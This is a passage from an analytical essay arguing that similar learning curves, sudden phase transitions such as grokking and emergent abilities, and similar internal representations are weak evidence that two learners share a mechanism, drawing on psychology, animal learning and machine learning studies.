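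He calls these accounts complementary, so more than one may apply to a single network. Different accounts could apply to two networks with matching power laws.

Novikov does infer structure from curves in one case. In reinforcement learning, where a learner improves through rewards, the error may fall exponentially with the number of internal updates but as a power law with the number of interactions with the environment. He suggests looking for a fast process nested inside a slow one when both patterns appear. This is a sensible starting point, but by his own argument the curves alone cannot establish that the nested process exists.

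### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose that a large group of learners faces a task with two possible answers. Each learner guesses at first, and is right half the time, but at some point works out the rule and is always right from then on. On every trial, a learner who is still guessing has a 10% chance of making this jump. After *t* trials, a proportion 0.9^*t* of the group is still guessing, so the average accuracy is

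1 − 0.5 × 0.9^*t*

The group's average accuracy is about 83% after 10 trials and 94% after 20. A single gradual learner who starts at 50% and removes a tenth of the remaining error on each trial has exactly the same curve, even though nobody in the group ever has an 83% chance of answering correctly.

The individual records still contain the difference, but the average does not. A learner in the group who makes a mistake must still be guessing, so the answers before that learner's last mistake are right about half the time, however late the mistake comes. By the time the gradual learner makes a late mistake, its accuracy has already risen well above half.

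The psychologist William Estes set out the general problem in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956). Averaging can change the form of a curve. The average of several straight lines is a straight line, but the average of exponentials with different rates is not an exponential. Estes still thought group curves were useful, because a researcher can start with a hypothesis about individuals, work out the average it implies and check that against the data. It is a mistake, however, to infer the form of the individual curves from the average.

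Psychologists made this mistake when they studied practice. For decades, they treated the power law as the law relating response time to the number of trials. In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort re-examined the evidence using 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. An exponential fitted better than a power law in all the unaveraged data sets, and averaging biased the comparison towards the power law, as the gamma mixture predicts.

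The same three psychologists and a fourth colleague later revised this conclusion in *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018). They object that both formulas assume that improvement slows steadily from the start, which is sometimes clearly false. After accounting for some formulas being more flexible than others, the paper supports a delayed exponential in a clear majority of the experimental tasks. Anyone who had claimed that a network learns as people do because both follow a power law of practice would have compared the network with an artefact.

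Research on animals went through a similar correction. *The Learning Curve* (2004), by Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam, analysed individual records from pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in several standard experiments. Most animals went abruptly from their untrained to their trained level of responding, often within about ten trials, but at different times. Gallistel and colleagues concluded that the familiar smooth curve was an artefact of averaging across animals.

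But individual animals do not always learn in steps. Justin Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted a separate curve to each rat in a group learning to approach a food dispenser, as Gallistel and colleagues had suggested. Responding often began late but then rose fairly gradually. A flexible curve called a Weibull function fitted each rat's responses as well as a formula that assumes an underlying association grows exponentially from the start but affects behaviour only after it passes a threshold. So even without averaging, the curve was compatible with more than one account of what was happening inside the animal.

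Smoothing one animal's record can make a sudden change look gradual, just as averaging over many animals can. Researchers often plot the proportion of correct responses in a moving window of trials. If an animal jumps from 50% to 100% correct at a single trial, a window of 51 trials turns the jump into a ramp about 50 trials long. Deliano, Tabelow and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, showed that such windows bias the curve whenever performance changes inside them. They used data from 20 gerbils trained over three sessions of 60 trials to avoid a mild shock by jumping a hurdle. Of their three example animals, one switched during the first session, one during the second and one between the two. The usual moving-window method ignores breaks between sessions, so it would smooth over a change that happened during a break.

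Performance can also lag behind knowledge. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) review experiments in which mice heard one tone that meant licking would bring water and another that meant they should not lick. On a few trials, the experimenters made no water available. Early in training, the mice distinguished the tones better on these trials than on the rewarded ones. Rats and ferrets gave nearly identical results. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that animals learn the rule quickly and in much the same way, but express it more slowly and variably. They suggest that thirst and exploration may account for some of the errors on rewarded trials.

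A mouse can therefore have two learning curves for the same task at the same time, a fast one from unrewarded trials and a slow one from rewarded trials. Anyone comparing a mouse with a network has to choose between them, and the choice may determine whether the mouse's curve matches the network's. Even the unrewarded trials are not a pure measure of knowledge because, as Moore and Kuchibhotla acknowledge, they still depend on a response that the mouse learned when water was available.

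Moore and Kuchibhotla recommend aligning the animals' learning curves at the trial where each animal reaches a set level of performance, instead of at the start of training, so that averaging doesn't hide sudden changes. This would recover the jumps in the invented example above. But it can also exaggerate how sudden learning is. A gradual but erratic learner is likely to reach the criterion during a lucky run, so its performance will seem to rise sharply at that point.

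Using individual data does not remove all of these problems. *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) compared models fitted to individuals with models fitted to averages, and treated both as risky ways to estimate the underlying processes. Individual records are noisier, and a flexible model can fit the noise. Averaging can also mislead in studies of networks, where researchers commonly average runs with different random seeds. If each run improves suddenly but at a different step, the average will look gradual.

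### How much a good fit should persuade

In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler asked why psychologists find matching curves so convincing. They argued that a good fit alone leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. A theory with enough adjustable parameters might fit any result. The data might also be so variable that they would agree with many other theories. Even a theory that rules out some results gains little support from a good fit if nobody expected those results anyway. Roberts and Pashler therefore wanted researchers to say which plausible outcomes a theory rules out, and to show that the data are precise enough to exclude them.

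Comparisons between learners are particularly open to this criticism because the researcher can usually adjust one of the learners. For instance, Rubruck and colleagues tuned their network to match average human accuracy, so the agreement in average accuracy was hardly a discovery.

Bayes' theorem shows how small the resulting change of mind should be. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that someone gives a shared mechanism a probability of 0.2. Matching curves have a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is shared and 0.6 if it is not, because so many processes lead to the same few shapes. After seeing a match, the probability of a shared mechanism is

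(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

Matching learning curves are 1.5 times as likely if the two learners share a mechanism as if they don't. If the researcher tuned one learner until it matched the other, a match without a shared mechanism becomes more likely. Raising the probability of such a match from 0.6 to 0.85 leaves the final probability of a shared mechanism at 0.21, close to its starting value.

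With the original figures, a mismatch between the curves would have changed the probability of a shared mechanism more than a match. A mismatch has a probability of 0.1 if the mechanism is shared and 0.4 if it isn't, so it would lower the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.2 to about 0.06. This assumes that learners with the same mechanism nearly always have similar curves, which is often false. Two networks with the same learning rule but different learning rates may improve at very different speeds. A mismatch is strong evidence against a shared mechanism only if the researcher has already accounted for such differences.

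### What richer records can distinguish

A learning curve reduces the learner to one number at each moment. Defenders of comparisons between learners can reply, with support from several experiments, that this is a fault of the measurement and that a more detailed record would distinguish mechanisms that produce the same curve.

Learners can differ in the order in which they pick up the parts of a task. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, had networks learn a linear relationship between inputs and outputs. Such a relationship can be broken down into independent components, some stronger than others. Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent learned the strongest component first and the others later. Meta-learners, which are networks trained beforehand on many similar problems so that they can learn new ones from a few examples, learned almost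 all of the components together.

The learners differ in more than speed. Stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis can make a fast learner's overall curve resemble a slow learner's, but it cannot make components learned one after another look as if they were learned together. Rabinowitz found the same contrast in a nonlinear task and in a reinforcement-learning task. The results also cast doubt on the idea that networks always learn the dominant pattern first, since the order depends partly on the learner's prior expectations about the task.

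Another kind of detail is what happens inside the learner. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) tested whether a researcher could recover a network's learning rule from the sort of data a neuroscientist might collect. They trained 1,056 networks, using four learning rules, ten architectures and four tasks, three with images and one with sounds. Two of the rules, Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, use backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight contributes to the error. The other two, feedback alignment and information alignment, send the error back through a separate set of connections, which may be more plausible in a brain.

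Nayebi and colleagues recorded statistics throughout training that summarized each layer's weights, the activity of its units and how strongly its output responded to changes in its input. They then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics, without information about the architecture or task. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy on each of the four rules |
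|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 42% to 77% |
| Small neural network | 51% to 71% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | Above 99% |

The random split between training and test data may have inflated the random forest's impressive result. The test set contained more items than there were networks, so the items were evidently single layers. Unless the split kept each network's layers together, the classifier could have been trained on some layers of a network and tested on others. Testing on entirely unfamiliar networks avoids this problem. When Nayebi and colleagues held back every network with a given architecture, the random forest did only slightly worse. It did worse still on unfamiliar tasks, especially when it was trained on networks that learned from labelled images and tested on networks that learned without labels.

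Networks trained with information alignment and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum reached similar accuracy on a large image-recognition task, so task performance alone would have been a poor guide to which rule had trained them. The classifiers easily told the two rules apart using any one of the three kinds of internal measurement.

Neuroscientists can record only a small part of a brain, and their recordings are noisy. Nayebi and colleagues simulated these conditions with one architecture and the two more brain-like rules, so chance accuracy was 50%. With complete, noiseless data, the classifier was 89% accurate from the weights and 86% accurate from the activity. With the heaviest noise and only 0.003% of the units, roughly the share of visual cortex that current electrodes can record, accuracy from the weights fell to 52%, while accuracy from the activity fell only to 82%.

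A few measurements spread widely over training were also more useful than the same number taken close together, and a classifier trained on one third of the learning period did worse on the other two thirds. Nayebi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which time-averaged recordings from the visual cortex of adult monkeys could not separate many kinds of learning rule. The monkeys were passively viewing images, so the recordings may have missed the changes that distinguish one rule from another.

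All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers knew the right answer. The classifier also had to choose one of four rules, so it would mislabel a brain that used a fifth, perhaps with high confidence. Even a correct answer would identify only the learning rule, not the circuits it produced.

Researchers can also work out in advance what each learning rule predicts and compare the predictions with the recordings. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) does this for supervised learning, in which the learner receives the correct output, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives only a reward. In a brain-machine interface, a decoder turns neural activity into an output such as cursor movement, so the experimenter knows exactly how each recorded neuron affects the output. Unlike a reinforcement learner, a supervised learner needs its own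 estimate of this mapping to decide which neurons to adjust. If the estimate is wrong, the two rules should change the activity in different directions.

The test subtracts the average activity in early trials from the average in late trials and checks which rule's prediction correlates better with the difference. In simulations of a simple linear network, it identified the correct rule whenever the learner's estimate differed enough from the true mapping. If the estimate were perfect, both rules would predict a change in the same direction, and recording more neurons would not help this test distinguish them.

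## Why similar phase transitions are weak evidence

Two learners that both stay flat for a long time and then jump may do so for different reasons. A jump can come from the way the researcher scores the learner, from the equation that its progress follows, or from a real reorganisation inside it. Even if both learners reorganise, they may do so in different ways. A shared jump makes them look more alike than a shared smooth curve would, because most learners improve quickly and then level off, and fewer jump.

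### Jumps that come from the measure

Suppose a language model has to write a 20-token answer and scores a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the model scores the point with probability *p*²⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

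A modest improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 on single tokens therefore turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this reasoning against claims of "emergent abilities", which are supposedly absent from small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. These jumps occur as models get bigger, not as one model trains, but the arithmetic is the same. They tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they scored whole answers as right or wrong, performance jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, it improved steadily. Smaller models that had appeared to score zero were above chance when tested on more questions.

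In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced new "emergent abilities" in image networks by choosing a sharp enough measure. Novikov warns that, for learners in general, a pass mark set at an arbitrary level of error can turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one. Two learners may therefore both show a sudden jump only because a researcher scored them as pass or fail.

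The choice of measure does not explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) found three tasks on which performance jumped even under measures that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training and replaced accuracy with continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer. Performance still changed abruptly once the models' loss on their training text fell below a certain value.

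The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The statistic divides the range of scores by the typical step between one model size and the next. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, even though the last step, from 20% to 90%, is plainly a jump.

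### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that differs from both sides of this debate. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. The proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trains only one model at each size, as researchers usually do, will see a jump wherever an unsuccessful run is followed by a successful one at the next size. On a related counting task, some seeds gave a sharp jump and others an almost straight line.

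The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of loss, so the split was not an effect of the scoring. They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They randomised its final attention layer and output layer 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions:

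- With 5% multiple-choice questions, most copies scored close to zero because they had not learned the answer format.
- With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25%, the level of guessing, or more.
- With more than 20%, every copy scored around 25% or above.

There was still a real threshold. No transformer with a single layer could add the longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher who did only one run at each size could easily misplace the threshold.

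Two series of models with the same architecture, data and training settings can therefore differ in whether they show a jump at all. If one learner shows a jump and another doesn't, the difference may be due to the seed. When both show a jump at the same point, that may also be due to the seed.

### Jumps that come from the equation

Performance can also jump on a continuous measure, in every run, without any change in how the learner works. Take a network with only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, that multiplies its input by both of them in turn. Its task is to multiply the input by *s*. If the weights start out equal, and *a* stands for their product, gradient descent in small steps gives

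d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both change slowly while they are small. As they grow, they speed each other up until *a* approaches *s*. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli derived this equation for much larger networks in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019). They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but can compute only linear functions, and found that each independent component of the task followed its own curve of this kind.

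This is the logistic equation, and its solution is an S-shaped curve. With *s* = 1 and *t* measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, a network that starts at *a* = 0.001 reaches one half at about *t* = 3.5, and one that starts at *a* = 0.000001 reaches it at about *t* = 6.9. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 in both cases. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau without slowing the rise, so the jump looks more sudden on a plot of the whole run.

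Novikov obtains the same equation for a learner with no weights at all. It masters situations one by one, and its chance of mastering a new one is proportional to the share, *L*, that it already knows. The average gain on each trial is then

*μL*(1 − *L*)

where *μ* is a constant. At first the learner knows too little to learn quickly, and at the end there is little left to learn. This learner fills in a list and the network adjusts two numbers that multiply each other, but their curves have the same shape and depend on the starting point in the same way. The spread of an infection through a closed population can follow this equation too.

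An experimenter can tell the network from Novikov's learner only by changing something that the equation leaves out. Fixing *w*₂ at 1 turns the network's equation into d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, which gives an exponential curve with no plateau. Novikov's learner has no second weight, but its plateau disappears if the chance of mastering a new situation no longer depends on what the learner already knows.

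The theory of bifurcations explains why such coincidences are common. A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in some setting alters the number or the stability of a system's steady states. If the two-weight network has weight decay of strength *λ*, its equation becomes

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *λ* − *a*)

When *λ* is greater than *s*, the product shrinks to zero and the network never learns. When *λ* is smaller than *s*, even a tiny starting value grows until it reaches *s* − *λ*. Adding forgetting at rate *f* to Novikov's learner has a similar effect:

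d*L*/d*t* = *L*(*μ* − *f* − *μL*)

Both equations can be rescaled to d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*r* − *x*), where *r* measures the distance from the threshold. Nearly any smooth system close to a bifurcation of this type reduces to this equation, which mathematicians call a normal form. All such systems also slow down in the same way near the threshold, because the time *x* takes to grow from a small value scales as 1/*r*. If two learners both slow down like this, they probably have the same type of bifurcation, but they may have no parts in common. Physicists study a related kind of agreement between unlike systems, which they group into universality classes.

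Samanta, Hazan and Levin (2026), in *Training Ecosystems*, found abrupt changes in a system that few people would call a learner. They simulated two interacting populations, repeatedly added animals to one of them, and measured how long it took to recover. The equations were fixed and included no separate store for memories. In 3.1% of roughly 220,000 settings, the recovery time changed abruptly to a new stable level after a particular number of disturbances. They call this "number learning", although even low levels of noise disrupted it. They stress that their results apply to any system with similar equations. For the same reason, observing such a change reveals little about what the system is made of.

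### Grokking in unlike learners

Other jumps do seem to involve a reorganisation of the learner. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several statistics, including word length and vocabulary use, changed suddenly within the same narrow period of training, though the change was not visible in the loss curve. Because these statistics are continuous, an all-or-nothing score cannot explain the jump. They all describe one model, however, so they are less independent than their number suggests. The result doesn't show that another model with a similar jump has reorganised in the same way.

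Grokking (delayed generalisation) is a better test of that inference, because researchers have produced it in very different learners. The simplest may be in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023), where one linear function, the "student", learns by gradient descent to copy another, the "teacher". The student's answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a fixed threshold.

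The delay depends mainly on *λ*, which here stands for the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. If *λ* is below 1, the training loss and the test loss eventually shrink at about the same rate, but the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √*λ*)². It therefore passes the threshold later. With a learning rate of *η*, the delay is approximately

ln(1/(1 − √*λ*)) / (2*η*(1 − √*λ*)²)

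With four examples per dimension, *λ* is 0.25, the test loss is 4 times the training loss and the delay is about 1.4/*η*. With 1.2 examples per dimension, *λ* is about 0.81, the test loss is 100 times the training loss and the delay is about 115/*η*. Nothing happens inside the student when its test loss passes the threshold. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in accuracy is an artefact of how they define accuracy and does not mark a change from memorising to understanding.

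Miller and colleagues also produced grokking in linear regression. They used two training points, added three irrelevant inputs, and started the model with large weights on those inputs and a near-zero weight on the useful one. A penalty on complexity then slowly moved the weights towards a solution that worked on new examples. When they removed the penalty, the model no longer grokked. Levi and colleagues' simplest model groks without a penalty, so even two linear models trained by gradient descent can grok for different reasons.

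Gaussian processes, which predict values for new inputs from their similarity to known ones, grokked without such a contrived starting point. They too stopped grokking without a complexity penalty. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) reports that ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, also groks.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking in recursive feature machines, which do not learn by gradient descent. Such a machine repeats three steps:

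1. It fits the training examples exactly, using a method that predicts from the similarity between inputs.
2. It calculates which directions in the input have most influence on its predictions.
3. It stretches the inputs along those directions and starts again.

The model's training error is zero in every round. On arithmetic modulo 61, its accuracy on new examples stayed close to zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. The test loss was also flat at first, even when measured only on the correct answer, so right-or-wrong scoring did not cause the plateau. Meanwhile, the matrix that stretches the inputs was changing almost steadily, acquiring a pattern of diagonal stripes, which suits arithmetic that wraps round. The sudden rise in accuracy came from this gradual change.

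Mallinar and colleagues argue that neural networks and recursive feature machines find similar algorithms for this task. They found the same striped pattern in the networks' weights as in the recursive feature machines, and the networks learned much faster when the researchers first transformed the inputs with random matrices that had this pattern. Their argument does not rely on the similar jumps. If they are right, the two learners share something like an algorithm but not a learning rule. Levi and colleagues' linear student also groks, but it does not learn features of this kind.

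### Competing causes of grokking

Researchers do not agree on what causes these transitions even in neural networks. Miller and colleagues sort the main theories into three groups. In the first, weight decay slowly moves the network into a region of moderate weights where it generalises better. In the second, a general circuit forms slowly and eventually replaces memorised solutions that formed faster. In the third, training changes from "lazy", where the network's features hardly move, to "rich", where it learns new ones. Other proposals include "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss.

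In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) propose another cause of delayed generalisation, related to computer arithmetic. Networks that choose between several answers usually turn their raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each output. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can reduce its loss by multiplying all its raw outputs by the same number greater than one, which doesn't change any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that after the network had fitted its training examples, the weight updates largely scaled up the outputs in this way, and they argue that this delays generalisation.

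The growing outputs also eventually cause rounding errors. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves exactly 1. When the correct answer's output is far above the others, the computer rounds the others away and calculates a loss of exactly zero. The gradient for the correct answer vanishes too, and learning can stop. On this account, the growing outputs delay grokking, and the rounding errors prevent it.

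Prieto and colleagues tested both claims by changing the training. When they replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay in settings where they had previously never generalised. The networks' weights grew during this process, so grokking does not require them to shrink. In a second experiment, they removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights. This eliminated the delay, and a transformer reached 100% accuracy on new subtraction problems within 400 steps. They also gave networks the numbers in a more compact code that was harder to memorise. Accuracy on training and test examples then rose together, although the task was still modular addition.

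These experiments are good evidence about the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained, but they do not show that the same process causes grokking elsewhere. For instance, *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a model that groks without slingshots, regularisation or numerical precision problems. Most proposed causes of grokking have a counterexample like this.

| Proposed cause or condition | A learner that groks without it |
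|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Recursive feature machines |
| Weight decay | Prieto and colleagues' networks with the modified softmax |
| Shrinking weights | The same networks, whose weights grew |
| A change from lazy to rich training | Linear estimators, which learn no new features |
| Growing outputs in a softmax | Linear estimators and recursive feature machines |

If grokking occurs in a learner that lacks a supposedly essential ingredient, that ingredient is not essential. But we can't tell from the learning curve which of the remaining causes is at work.

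Suppose a researcher trains a new kind of learner on a small set of examples that it can easily memorise, and it groks. Most of the theories predict this. If the probability of grokking is 0.8 when the learner does not share the mechanism of earlier cases, and at most 1 when it does, the likelihood ratio for a shared mechanism is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25. Someone who gave a shared mechanism a 20% chance beforehand should raise it to 24% at most.

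### The case of the induction heads

The best-known argument that infers a mechanism from a phase transition concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns in text. Olsson and colleagues found a small bump in the loss curve at the point in training when these heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. They proposed that induction heads might produce most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. To support this, they studied 34 transformers and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times.

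They knew the jump alone was not enough, and graded their evidence by model size and the strength of the claim. In the table below, MLPs are the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers of most transformers.

| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
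| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades fall from left to right because there is progressively less evidence besides the jump. In the smallest models, Olsson and colleagues could work out the circuit and remove it. In larger ones, they identified induction heads only by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, and two heads can behave alike while using different circuits.

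In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads, which copy a particular token, with function-vector heads, which produce a representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". They disabled each kind of head and measured how well models performed a task after seeing a few examples of it. Performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

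The two sets of heads overlapped little, and the function-vector heads tended to lie in slightly deeper layers. But function-vector heads also scored fairly highly as induction heads, and many had been induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads may therefore help function-vector heads to form. In that case, induction heads and in-context learning could appear together even though other heads are responsible for most of the in-context learning in the finished model.

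Olsson and colleagues measured improvement over the course of a text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured performance on specific tasks. Induction heads could matter more for the first than for the second. Even so, Yin and Steinhardt's result is a serious problem for the broad claim that one mechanism produces most in-context learning in both small and large models.

Such experiments also need a control, since disabling almost any part of a network may do some damage. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) includes one for models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. It compares the effect of disabling the 2% of heads in each layer that copy most strongly with the effect of disabling the same number of heads chosen at random.

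### When a transition is informative

A transition becomes much better evidence when a researcher can move it in a way that the proposed mechanism predicts and competing explanations do not.

Varying the amount of training data is a poor way to test whether two systems share a mechanism. Power and colleagues found that a smaller training set greatly lengthened the delay before grokking, but nearly every theory predicts that. In Levi and colleagues' model, fewer examples increase the gap between test loss and training loss. In Prieto and colleagues' account, fewer examples are easier to memorise, so the outputs start to grow sooner.

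Numerical precision distinguishes these two accounts better. Prieto and colleagues found that networks stopped improving sooner when the softmax used 16-bit arithmetic and later when it used 64-bit arithmetic. Levi and colleagues' student has no softmax, so their account does not predict this pattern.

An exact prediction can also distinguish theories that agree about the direction of a change. Levi and colleagues' formula implies that the delay should become about 83 times as long when *λ* rises from 0.25 to 0.81. Observing that increase would be stronger evidence for their formula than for a theory that predicts only a longer delay, because many other increases would have contradicted the formula. However, another system with the same equation would pass this test too, so a researcher has to change one of the system's parts to learn about them.

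Olsson and colleagues made a change of this kind when they altered the architecture of one-layer models to let them form induction heads. In-context learning appeared, even though the rival explanation requires combining information across layers, which a one-layer model cannot do. The result therefore favours induction heads as the explanation, at least in small models. It is not decisive, because the alteration gave the model easier access to the preceding token, which other computations could also have used.

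Zhao and colleagues showed that changing the random seed can also move a jump or remove it. A researcher therefore needs enough runs in each condition to tell a predicted shift from variation between seeds.

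## What similar internal representations add

Learning curves and sudden jumps show only how well a learner performs. A researcher can also give two learners the same inputs and compare the internal activity each input produces. This comparison provides richer evidence than a curve, but a high similarity score has several possible explanations. Even if both learners do represent the same content, that is poor evidence about how either one learned it.

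### How researchers compare internal states

The units of a network do not pair up one-to-one with the units of another network or the neurons of a brain. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by measuring the distances between inputs within each system and comparing those distances across systems. For example, two tiny networks might have one internal unit each. For pictures of a cat, a dog, a car and a bus, the unit's activity is 0, 1, 4 and 6 in network A, and 0, 2, 5 and 6 in network B. The distance between two pictures is the difference in activity.

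| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 2 |
| car, bus | 2 | 1 |
| dog, car | 3 | 3 |
| cat, car | 4 | 5 |
| dog, bus | 5 | 4 |
| cat, bus | 6 | 6 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns, which is 0.89 here.

Neighbour overlap ignores the distances and considers only which inputs lie closest together. If N_A(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in network A, and N_B(*i*) is the same for network B, then

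overlap = average over all *i* of |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*

where the bars count the inputs that the two sets share. With *k* = 1 the overlap is 1, because both networks pair the cat with the dog and the car with the bus. The same two networks therefore match perfectly on one measure and imperfectly on the other.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares the similarities between inputs, but its score depends mostly on the directions in which activity varies most. To compare a network with a brain, researchers often use linear prediction instead. They record the network's activity for many images and fit a weighted sum of it to the brain's responses, with a penalty on large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images left out of the fitting. In model stitching, researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another and check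 whether the combination still works.

### What a high score leaves open

Two networks might both separate animals from vehicles, one using a unit that responds to metal and the other a unit that responds to straight edges. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) cites earlier work with artificial datasets in which representational similarity analysis (RSA) failed to distinguish networks that encoded different features. Two learners can therefore get a high similarity score because they share a task, even when they solve it in different ways.

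Shared inputs can also make systems' representations similar. Two photographs of a beach at sunset have similar pixels, so almost any system, even an untrained one, will respond similarly to both. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) cites a method for removing this effect from RSA and CKA.

Another problem with linear prediction is that a regression with hundreds of features to weight may predict the brain's responses from features that the brain does not use. The Transmitter's *Trading places* makes a similar point about Brain-Score, a platform that ranks models by how well they predict neural recordings. Its analogy is the drug L-DOPA, which relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict the relief of symptoms, but treating the headaches would leave those symptoms unchanged.

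Finally, two systems can represent the same content but compute it by different operations, as the two averaging programs did. To find out how a system produces or uses some content, a researcher has to intervene on the system, for instance with an interchange intervention.

### Stitching together unlike networks

In model stitching, the researcher freezes both networks and trains only a simple layer between them. If the combination is at least as accurate as the second network alone, researchers usually call the two networks compatible at that point. Many have taken compatibility as a sign that the networks capture similar information.

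Smith and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own colour, so a network could solve the task from either shape or colour. They trained one network to rely on colour and another to rely on shape, then stitched the first into the second. At every layer they tried, the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone.

The colour network might have passed on some information about shape that it did not use itself. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the test with plain coloured images that contained no digits, and stitched the colour network into one trained on grey digits. The combination sorted the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the second network on its own digits. They also replaced the first network with random noise arranged in clusters, one for each class, and again found full compatibility. Larger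 networks gave mixed results. By the last layer, two of the three combinations below beat the second network's accuracy on its own task, but the one that began with the altered-texture classifier fell short at every layer:

| First part | Second part | Accuracy at earliest layer | Accuracy at last layer | Second network on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | Photograph classifier | 5% | 100% | 76% |
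| Photograph classifier | Birdsong classifier | 15% | 88% | 78% |
| Classifier trained on photographs with altered texture | Photograph classifier | 11% | 49% | 76% |

Smith and colleagues think that stitching works when the first part separates the classes into clear clusters. The connecting layer can then move each cluster to where the second network expects a class. When they spread the noise out so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. A successful stitch may therefore show little more than that both networks separate the classes, which their accuracy already suggests.

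Researchers normally stitch networks that do the same task on the same data. The noise and birdsong experiments departed from that practice, so a defender of stitching could set their results aside, but the first colour experiment followed it. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also reports that the usual method, which trains the connecting layer to produce the right answers, can rate a layer as less similar to itself than to other layers. The paper favours training the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's normal activity instead.

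*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that this alternative can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that the later layers ignore. The paper attributes the misleading results to a failure to compare invariances, the changes in the input that each network ignores. Comparing them should help in the colour experiment, since one network ignores shape and the other ignores colour. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a mapping that exists.

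### Whether models converge on one representation

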